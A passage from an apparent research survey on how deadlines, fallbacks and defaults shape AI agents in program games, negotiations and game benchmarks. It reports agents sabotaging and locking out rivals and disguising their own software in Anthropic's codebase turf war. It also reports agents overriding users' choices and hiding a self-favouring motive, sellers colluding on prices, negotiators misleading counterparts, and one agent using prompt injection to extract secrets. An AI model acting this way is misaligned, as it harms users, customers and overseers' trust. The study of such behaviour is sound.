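3. A's program then stays fixed while the model rewrites B's in the same way.
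4. After a set number of turns, the procedure returns the best pair of programs found so far, which may not be the latest pair.

The method quickly found the best outcome in three small games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one, each player gets 11 if both choose the first option, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. An agent that can read the other's program avoids the danger of guessing wrong. In a harder task, where two agents gather food on a grid, performance swung widely and fell in the later stages. The procedure fell back to the pair of programs from step 16, so later bad rewrites didn't affect the result.

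That fallback is uncontroversial only because the players share a payoff. In chicken, taking turns would end the monthly alternation, but the sequence of turns would decide who gets the better deal. If both buyers start with the usual order, the first to rewrite its program doubles its order, the other's best reply is to keep the usual order, and neither then gains by changing. The first buyer gets 5 and the second gets 1, so the two companies would disagree about which pair of programs was best. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the method would lead both sides to defect, because its finished programs don't receive each other's code and so can't make cooperation conditional on it.

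Lin and colleagues use source code because a neural network's parameters communicate a strategy poorly. A network may have billions of parameters, and two networks that behave alike can have very different ones. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) nevertheless develops a theory for agents whose behaviour depends on each other's parameters, and proves that some of these games have equilibria. Readable code may therefore be more of a practical requirement than a theoretical one.

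### When the interpreter supplies the default

Glass replaces code with plain language. In the dictator game, the first player receives some money and decides whether to split it equally or keep it all. In Glass's version, each player submits a short document describing how it would decide, and a language model reads both documents and applies the first player's strategy. Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

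One strategy, Mirror, shares only with players who would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule is equally consistent with both sharing or both keeping, and reasoning further about what each copy would do never settles which. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 when Glass repeated the exercise with them. The default came from the model interpreting the strategies, and Glass calls it "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

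Mirror finished first, and the strategy that always keeps the money finished last. If the judge had decided that one pairing the other way, Mirror would have tied for third. Two companies that let a model interpret their agents' policies would rely on a similar default, whether or not anyone chose it.

A strategy called Chivalry avoids the infinite regress by treating each player the way that player would treat someone who always shares. This imaginary person's behaviour is fixed, so Chivalry doesn't have to predict how the other player would respond to Chivalry. The tournament doesn't show that any of these strategies is best in general, since each one's score depends on the other eight.

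### When agents see only part of the other side

Companies will often know something about each other's agents without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues varied the amount of information directly, using eight simple programs instead of language models. Each program received an imperfect signal about which opponent it faced, and cooperated only if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with that opponent under full information.

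When programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate, while those that required only 50% confidence needed a signal that removed 14% of the uncertainty, or 7% if it measured similarity in code instead of behaviour.

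So a company that hides slightly more of its agent's design could lose all cooperation or notice no difference, depending on how close it was to the threshold. These percentages are specific to this library and would not carry over to language models. The existence of a single threshold also depends on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem described in the theory section. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but the change doesn't happen at one point.

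### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's experiment with a turf war over a codebase, introduced in the first section, shows what can happen when agents start with no information about each other. Three copies of one Claude model worked on separate machines. Each had to convert a program on a shared fourth machine into a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and had enough control over that machine to shut the others out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

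The agents soon concluded that others were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage. They cut off one another's access, stopped one another's software and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
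- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going when the time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some resolution within two hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved, and most of their other episodes ended by force.

The four-hour limit had no fallback that chose a language, so an unsettled episode stopped with the dispute still open. The agents' own fallback was passivity. As in the game of chicken, an agent that gives way leaves the result to whichever agent keeps going. That at least stops the fighting, but it rewards the most stubborn agent, regardless of its user's claim to the codebase.

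A truce wasn't always peaceful or good for the users. Anthropic counted some Mythos episodes as truces even though one agent had won by force before reversing what it had done and negotiating. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to build all three versions and keep the one that performed best. The Rust agent proposed the contest expecting to win, and reasoned about how to avoid looking as if it was choosing favourable measures. The other two conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. A commentary, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), objects that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to the users. The project could have only one language, so at least two users would have been disappointed, but they could still have made the choice themselves. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked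 for a person to intervene, which is a better fallback when somebody is available to answer.

The trials can't show how often such conflicts happen, because Anthropic created this one deliberately, although it says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design. They also don't isolate why the newer models did better, since model generations differ in many ways besides how well they anticipate others' reactions. Anthropic also found that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, so more capable models can be quicker to use force as well as better at negotiating.

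Comparing these fights with the program games doesn't show that visible code prevents conflict, because the program games used other models and simpler tasks, and their players knew from the start that they had an opponent. A fair test would run the turf war twice with the same model, once as Anthropic did and once with each agent's instructions visible to the others. I suspect that merely learning of the others' instructions would prevent much of the early sabotage, but these trials don't test that.

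### The same default at the same time

Copies of one model are also prone to failure when they can't see each other's plans, because they tend to make the same choice. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together, 30 agents started work at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name. The chance that two agents picked at random had both chosen that name was 35%.

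No limit had expired in this case, so the name was a default only in the level-0 sense. But identical fallbacks fail in the same way. If two agents collide and both wait ten seconds before trying again, they will collide again. More reasoning may not help if both agents reason identically, as happened with the pairs of equal depth in the previous section. The harness can separate them by adding each agent's number to its branch name, or by making each wait a different random time.

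In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent may gain by asking more often than the others, but when they all speed up, none gets ahead and the system clogs. The valve buyers face the same incentive when each considers doubling its order. The figures come from one run, so they show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

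*DPBench* (2026) is a more controlled test based on a classic puzzle in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and waits forever for another. When five agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. When the agents took turns, four of the six models tested had no deadlocks, although the samples were small enough that the true rate could be as high as 16%. The agents made decisions the same way in both versions, so the improvement came from the harness making them take turns.

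Similar defaults can help agents whose goal is to match each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny. They didn't need to see each other's code, because a public listings board showed them what the others had done. This cooperation among the sellers came at their customers' expense.

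Agents may also fail to use information they already have. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. One fix for the food orders was to block an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This rescued more failed orders than simply running them again, so the benefit was not just luck on a second attempt.

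## Experiments: negotiating agents and what happens when time runs out

In a negotiation, a limit affects the terms as well as the length of the talks. An agent that refuses an offer has to consider what it will get if the talks reach the limit without a deal. The limit and the fallback can therefore change the price even when the agents agree long before reaching the limit.

### How the number of rounds sets the split

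Suppose a valve buyer and its supplier are dividing a gain of 1, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the supplier would accept. They take turns proposing a split, which the other side accepts or refuses. Each round of delay shrinks the gain by a tenth (a discount factor of 0.9), and if they haven't agreed by the end of the last round, both get nothing. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed alternating offers of this kind in 1982, but without a last round.

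The solution comes from working backwards. With one round, the proposer keeps everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, suppose the buyer proposes first. If the supplier refuses, it makes the last proposal and keeps everything, which is worth 0.90 at the start. The buyer therefore has to offer 0.90 and keeps 0.10. With three rounds, the buyer makes the last proposal as well as the first. A supplier that refuses the first offer can keep only 0.10 in the next round, which is worth 0.09 at the start, so the buyer offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91. If v(n) is the first proposer's share with n rounds to go, then

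v(n) = 1 − 0.9 × v(n−1), with v(0) = 0.

With no limit, the share settles where v = 1 − 0.9v, at about 0.53.

| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share if both get nothing at the end | First proposer's share if they split the gain equally at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0.53 | 0.53 |

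In the right-hand column, the fallback is instead an arbitrator who divides whatever is left of the gain equally after the last round. The number of rounds then hardly matters. Whoever proposes last has great power under a harsh fallback but almost none under an even split.

The shares alternate between odd and even round limits, much as the orders in chicken alternated with depth, but here the swings fade as the limit grows because each round of delay reduces the gain. Software agents may exchange messages seconds apart, so delay reduces it by almost nothing. With a discount factor of 1 and nothing for either side if they fail to agree, the side that makes the last proposal takes the whole gain, however many rounds there are. In theory, a programmer's choice to cap an exchange at ten proposals instead of eleven therefore determines which company gets the money.

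### How the outside option moves the split

Real negotiators usually have something to fall back on, such as another supplier. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that takes this outside option into account by choosing the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A would get 20 without a deal while B would get nothing. If A's share is x, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. A gets 60 and B gets 40, so each side gets its outside option plus half of the remaining 80. If neither side had an outside option, they would split the 100 equally, so A's option raises its share by 10 even though A never uses it.

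This assumes that A gets 20 automatically if the agents fail to agree. The result is different if A has to walk out to collect it. In the alternating-offers game with no round limit, A can expect at least 47 by staying, so a threat to leave for 20 isn't credible and doesn't change the split. A threat to leave for 60 would be credible. The outcome therefore depends on whether the fallback takes effect automatically when time runs out or an agent has to choose it.

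### A hiring negotiation against the clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how agents behave when the limit is a timeout in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate and negotiated seven terms, including salary, location and start date. Each had a private table of points. Some terms allowed a trade that benefited both sides. Starting on 1 August instead of 1 October gave the manager 4,000 more points and the candidate 1,200 fewer, while ten days of holiday instead of none did the reverse. Both preferred the largest training budget.

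An episode could end in three ways:

- One agent accepted the other's latest proposal.
- One agent took its outside option, which was another candidate or another job, worth 4,500 points to the agent that had it.
- The time ran out, or the turns did in runs with a turn limit.

The role instructions don't specify how many points an agent gets if time runs out, but they give both sides a strong reason to agree. In the main experiment, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two agents combined, compared with 9,000 if both took their outside options.

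The agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate. They had no clock, but they knew that the harness deducted time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. In one condition, they saw the total time only at the start. In the other, each incoming message also showed the seconds remaining. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, as the share of 100 negotiations that ended in a deal.

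| Time allowed | Told only the total | Given a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 33% |
| 6 minutes | 11% | 56% |
| All runs | 4% | 32% |

First and last offers were worth about the same with and without a countdown, and the agents used about the same number of words. But after adjusting for the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with a countdown. Without one, agents mostly kept bargaining over good offers until they had no time left to accept them.

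With turn limits of five to nine messages instead, the same model's agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of runs. Only five of the 500 runs failed, each because an agent chose its outside option. Agents under the time limit had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they had generally had more chances to agree than the agents that succeeded with a limit of five. An agent can count the messages in its transcript but can't tell from them how much time has passed. Sehgal and colleagues don't treat the comparison as exact, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for writing long messages.

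When speaking time no longer counted toward the limit, results depended sharply on the exact timeout. Agents told only the total time reached a deal in 1% of runs with 30 seconds of real time and in 83% with 60 seconds. A countdown raised those figures to 84% and 96%. At two minutes or more, nearly every run succeeded with or without a countdown. In a harder negotiation over eight terms of an animator's contract, where speaking time counted again, no run succeeded without a countdown. With one, 3% to 5% succeeded when the agents had six to eight minutes.

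### Telling an agent that time is short

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left and reminds it that the time matters. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with an instruction on every turn to act with urgency because a deadline was approaching. The instruction didn't include the time remaining, yet it led to more deals than the countdown did. So at least part of the agents' difficulty was in changing their behaviour under time pressure, and they didn't always need an exact clock.

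Copying this fix may be risky for an agent's owner. Both agents in the experiment received the same cue, so neither could take advantage of the other's hurry. A purchasing agent that is always told a deadline is near might concede too early to a supplier's agent that has no such instruction.

Two further tests had mixed results. In one, the harness repeated the total time on every turn but didn't show how much was left. In the other, agents had to estimate the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged before choosing a move. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the deal rate, compared with agents in the same batch of runs that were told the total time once. The countdown has two figures because it was part of both batches.

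| Model | Total repeated | Agent tracks time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28, +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21, +22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −3 | −2 | +9, +19 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently track time well enough when instructed to, so its original failure wasn't simply an inability to estimate time. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5 mini and sometimes hurt its performance. Without the speaking charge, GPT-5 mini closed 95% to 98% of deals when told only the total time, but 21% to 60% when it also had to track the time. The calculation may have used some of the available time, although the experiment doesn't establish that.

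### Long messages and long reasoning

The choice of model made as much difference as the countdown. The last two columns of the table below describe runs in which agents knew only the total time.

| Model | Deals, total only | Deals, countdown | Messages per run | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% | 5.8 | 106 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31% | 32% | 7.7 | 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12% | 27% | 3.8 | 99 |
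| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 3% | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% | 3.3 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1% | 3.2 | 142 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3% | 1.9 | 49 |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 tokens of private reasoning before each message. That took so long that most runs ended after about two messages. GPT-5 used about 1,800 tokens per message and had much the same problem. This extra reasoning wouldn't use up any turns under a turn limit and might improve the deal, but under a timeout it left the agents fewer chances to make one. Sehgal and colleagues therefore don't count these two results as evidence about awareness of time.

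The researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed because it negotiated poorly, but its long messages may have used up the time. Without reasoning, it averaged 208 words per message, or 83 seconds of simulated speech, so it had time for about three messages to settle seven terms. Testing the same model with a limit on turns instead of time would help distinguish between the two explanations.

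A high deal rate can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed 31% of deals, but its last offers were worth only about 9,100 points to the two sides combined, roughly what they would have got by both walking away. With a countdown, this fell to about 6,500. (Offers that left some terms blank may have pulled these averages down.)

Only five of the ten comparisons in the table are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Sehgal and colleagues caution that they can't explain why a method helps one model and harms another, that they tested few wordings, and that both negotiations were short. Companies can change the model behind a name without notice, and results for the same model shifted between the original runs and the follow-up tests in May 2026. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, though a harness can give any model a countdown.

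The experiment also had no human comparison group. Earlier research on people, such as a 1988 study by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, found that concessions grow and agreements cluster as a deadline approaches. Agents told only the total time showed little sign of this. But people can usually check a clock, so the agents given a countdown are the fairer comparison. People might also struggle to settle seven terms in four minutes.

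A harness could instead supply a better fallback, which is to accept the offer on the table when time runs out if it beats the outside option. Since the agents were letting good offers expire, this would probably have saved many of the deals. The experiment didn't test it, and a manager who knew the candidate's rule could exploit it by making an offer worth slightly more than 4,500 points and then stalling.

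### The Yale negotiations

Agents usually reach a deal when the limit is a number of rounds. The largest test with detailed results is *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study of 15,000 negotiations. A buyer and a seller bargained over listings such as second-hand goods. The buyer had a private maximum price, and the seller had a private minimum. The seller posted an opening price, and the agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. Both scored zero if either quit or if the tenth round ended without a deal.

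Each of the five models played both roles against all five, including a copy of itself. In two-thirds of the negotiations, some price would have benefited both sides. The table covers those negotiations and shows the average share of the gain each model kept when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
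| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

The best performer, o3, had both the largest share of each deal and the highest deal rate, whether buying or selling. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded quickly enough to close. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, finishing after an average of 5.7 rounds, and had both the lowest deal rate and the smallest share in that role.

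The zero fallback was the same for both sides, so it didn't directly favour either role. But sellers did better in nearly every pairing, and Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to sellers posting the first price. In the theory at the start of this section, by contrast, power comes from making the last proposal. Agents who don't know each other's limits can't work backwards from the end as easily, and a high opening price may influence what they think is possible.

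The study measured offers and didn't test the agents' predictions of each other. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% when selling to a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as the seller discovering how much each buyer will pay. But a seller that opened high with every buyer and conceded only under pressure would produce the same pattern without modelling the buyer.

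In the remaining third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the best result was no deal. Most agents recognised this, but not always against a strong opponent. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Quitting would have given them the fallback, which was better than selling at a loss.

The five models are old by late 2026, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives a more recent comparison from supply-chain bargaining.

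The study paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, so none used the fallback. How well a model did depended on its opponent. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 kept 38% of the gain against a copy of itself but 55% on average against the other two. A company therefore can't judge how its agent will do against a supplier's agent by testing it against a copy of itself.

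### Training an agent when no deal scores zero

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. The results show how a fallback can shape an agent during training. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. This taught them to hold out for better terms, which roughly doubled their share of the gain in most cases. But when the larger model played the seller against GPT-4.1, the share of possible deals it closed fell from 97% to 49%.

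This training probably reduced the larger model's share of the available gains. Before it, the model kept 39% of the gain in each deal, or about 38% of all the gains available. The highest average share any imitation-trained seller reached in any price range was 68%. Even at that share, closing 49% of deals would have captured only about 34% of the available gains.

The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. Part of the reward was the share of the gain the model secured. This part was zero both for walking away and for making a deal at a loss, so a seller facing a buyer who couldn't afford the item had little to lose by accepting. The larger model's deal rate rose to 99%, and its share of each deal fell back to 40%. After imitation training, the smaller model, playing against o3-mini, sold at a loss in only 0.25% of the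 cases where no good deal existed. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 6.5%.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for loss-making deals, so that an agent scores better by walking away than by accepting one. The pilot study used one training opponent, but the same problem could arise wherever a company rewards its agents for closing deals and not for refusing bad ones.

### Knowing the other side's limit

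If agents negotiated mainly by modelling each other, better information about the other side should help them. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* by having agents buy and sell groceries and other cheap goods. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a trade, both got nothing, although a profitable deal was always possible.

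Sometimes one agent knew its opponent's exact limit, while the opponent knew only a range. Theory suggests the informed side should get most of the gain. An informed seller, for example, could hold its price just below the buyer's maximum until the last round, when refusing would leave the buyer with nothing.

In all five models tested, the informed side did worse. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated and only the seller was informed, the buyer got 70% of the gain and the seller 29%. With GPT-5.5, the split was 59% to 41%. About two-thirds of the time, uninformed agents opened with a price the other side could never have accepted. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. They also tended to mislead the other side about their own limits, but gained nothing by it. Between 97.5% and 100% of the negotiations ended in a deal, so the informed agents rarely used the threat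 of the fallback to hold their price.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to play both buyer and seller, with each side maximising its own profit, the agents became more aggressive and sellers gained an advantage. The total gain also fell, which means that more negotiations failed, since every deal in this game realises the full gain.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar gap in negotiations over several terms. Agents given information about the other side's preferences described them accurately early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often responded to what the other side wanted without getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state a trade before each offer made individual moves look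 more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

People seem to use such information better, at least compared with older, smaller models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human negotiators with four OpenAI models in the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. It reports that people adjusted to the situation and inferred the other side's position, while the models tended to anchor at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of how much bargaining power they had.

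Deeper nesting of beliefs probably wouldn't have helped much in these experiments. The agents already had a correct one-level model of the other side but failed to use it to make a better offer.

### Stubborn agents and abandoned talks

High deal rates partly reflect cooperative opponents. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), buyers faced a seller designed to be unyielding. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, reached a deal in 6.6% of cases. A much smaller model trained for negotiation reached one in 40% and secured about four times as much of the possible saving overall.

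If no deal means getting nothing, a buyer is right to accept a small gain from a stubborn seller. But the fallback then favors the seller, and a seller that learns how the buyer's agent behaves has a reason to be stubborn every time. A better outside option would protect the buyer more reliably than refusing to yield.

Two agents can also get stuck without either intending to be stubborn. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examined transcripts of simulated consumer purchases and found that most deadlocks came from agents fixating on continuing to negotiate. The problem was worst among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Buyers with large budgets tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget when they could have bargained for less. They treated a spending limit meant to protect the user as something like a target.

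Simple rules can deadlock too. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) studies programs that don't use language models and concede only when the others have conceded as much. This is a sensible way for two agents to avoid giving too much away, but with three, the first and third may each wait for the second to make a new offer. The second doesn't make one because it would already accept the first agent's existing offer, which the third keeps rejecting. All three then repeat themselves until some outside limit stops them. The fix was to count accepting a new offer as a concession, so that the second agent's acceptance allows the others to make new offers. The loop arises because each agent's next move depends on another's, even though no nested beliefs are involved.

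Some talks end without any decision. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a business for a simulated year and bargain with simulated suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, but the agents never returned to 10.9% of all the negotiations they opened. If the same share of talks with honest suppliers was abandoned, counting those talks would lower a 96% deal rate to about 86%. The fallback in abandoned talks was that nothing happened, even though neither side had refused, so a buyer relying on such an agent might not find out until the goods failed to arrive.

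A record of "no deal" often doesn't show how the negotiation ended. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has five possible endings, and three count as disagreement: the agent rejects the offer, its counterpart walks away, or the rounds run out. The agent's owner would want to know which one occurred, because an agent that refused a bad price needs no repair, while one that ran out of rounds may need a reminder or a higher limit.

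### Markets with no fixed end to a haggle

Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for employees' belongings, had a gentler fallback than most laboratory games. If two agents failed to agree, the seller kept the item, the buyer kept the money, and both could try someone else. Anthropic doesn't mention a limit on the number of messages in a negotiation or a deadline for answering an offer. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, so most items stayed with their owners. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the unsold items had been through a failed negotiation and how many had attracted no interest.

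Each agent's outside option was to deal with another trader in the channel. One seller's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. In a parallel run of the market, an agent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Anthropic ran the market four times to compare models. Two runs used only Opus, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku. Participants didn't know which model they had. Those with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku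 in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Because there was no common deadline to exploit, the advantage went to the better model rather than to whoever could wait longest. The experiment didn't test whether Opus won by predicting the other side more accurately. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Opus's advantage may also have come from finding better trading partners.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each gave away a book and had an agent trade for another. Each agent first chatted with its user for about five minutes. When the agent and the user ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about their users. An agent that misjudges what its user wants can't tell whether an offer beats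 keeping what it has, so it will also misjudge when to walk away.

In both projects, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much. In Project Swap, agents told to be tough had a slight edge, according to a Chinese report on Anthropic's negotiation research, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Some cooperative agents deliberately made concessions so that everyone would get a book. This left few users without one, but the users of those agents got books they had ranked lower.

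Instructions mattered more in a much larger experiment. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from more than 40 countries competed by writing prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations. Agents with warm prompts did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Instructions may have mattered more partly because the competitors were trying to write the best possible negotiator, whereas many of Anthropic's employees gave only a passing remark about style.

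The competition also produced tactics that would make little sense against a person. 凤凰网 reports that in one negotiation, an agent used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to try to make its counterpart reveal private information. An agent that reveals its user's outside option this way loses much of the benefit of having one, because the other side then knows the lowest offer it needs to make and can wait until the deadline to make it.

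## Benchmarks: the default move recorded when an agent fails to answer

When a negotiation runs out of time, the fallback can be that nothing happens, but a game usually needs a move before the other players can continue. If a model times out, crashes or returns text that the harness can't parse, the harness can prompt it again, substitute a move, make the model forfeit, or discard the run. Most benchmarks retry first, so they differ mainly in what they do when the retries run out.

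These failures don't involve a regress. The limit applies to one agent's answer, and the cause may be as simple as a busy server. The default still affects who appears to cooperate and who wins, and the other players may respond to it as if it were a deliberate choice.

### Losing a turn, a hand or a game

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), agents instead write programs that play in tournaments, then revise them between rounds. *ChessArena* (2025) covers full games of chess, and *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) gives models winning endgames in Chinese chess. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares language models with specially trained players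 in a card game.

| Benchmark | Game | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Chess | Three retries | Lose the game |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Poker | One retry; 60 minutes per action | Check if that is free, otherwise fold |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Werewolf | A set number of retries | Lose the turn |
| Fu and colleagues | Chess, Gomoku | Any error; 10 seconds per move | Lose the game |
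| Fu and colleagues | Poker | Any error; 3 seconds per move | Fold the hand |
| *ChessArena* | Chess | Five retries | Lose the game |
| Chai and colleagues | Chinese chess | Four illegal moves in a row | Lose the game |
| *Alpha-Kitten* | Card game | No retries | Play a random legal move |

(Fu and colleagues state their fallback for errors. A program that runs out of time presumably gets the same treatment.)

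Losing a game is a much heavier penalty than folding a hand. If a failed move forfeits the game with no retries, a chess player that fails on 1% of its moves would lose about a third of its 40-move games for that reason alone (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%), while a poker player that folds on 1% of its decisions would lose a little money.

Fu and colleagues report how often each program failed. The table gives the share of first-round actions that ended in an error, for agents that shared a simple harness. Gomoku is a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row.

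| Agent's model | Gomoku | Poker | Bridge | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 21% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed 1.6 | 17% | 49% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek's chess program failed on every action and its bridge program never failed, but both scored 0. The scores alone don't distinguish a program that crashed from one that played badly.

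The failures also raised other agents' scores. A chess score is the average result against the five other agents, so beating a program that always concedes adds 0.20. More than half of GPT-5's score of 0.38 came from an opponent that never completed a move. Poker's milder fallback did less damage. Doubao's program had errors on nearly half its actions and still won 4% of its tournaments, while DeepSeek's, which had no errors, won 1%.

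Commercial coding agents had far fewer errors, although Gemini CLI's bridge program failed on 48% of its actions. Unfamiliar rules often raised error rates. Qwen3-Coder's rose from 0% to 91% in a modified version of poker.

A fallback can even replace the model. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek 3.1 sometimes produced no code. If that happened three times in a row, Fu and colleagues switched to an older model from the same company, so the older model may have written a program listed under the newer one's name.

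### GREEN or DEFECT

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large human experiment with language models as the players. Each player chooses GREEN or BROWN against all its neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who both choose GREEN earn 7 each, and two who both choose BROWN earn nothing. If they choose differently, BROWN earns 10 and GREEN earns 0. GREEN is therefore the cooperative choice, and the colour names are meant to make the prisoner's dilemma harder for a model to recognise. If a model fails ten times in a row, the harness records GREEN, which is one of the behaviours the researchers are counting.

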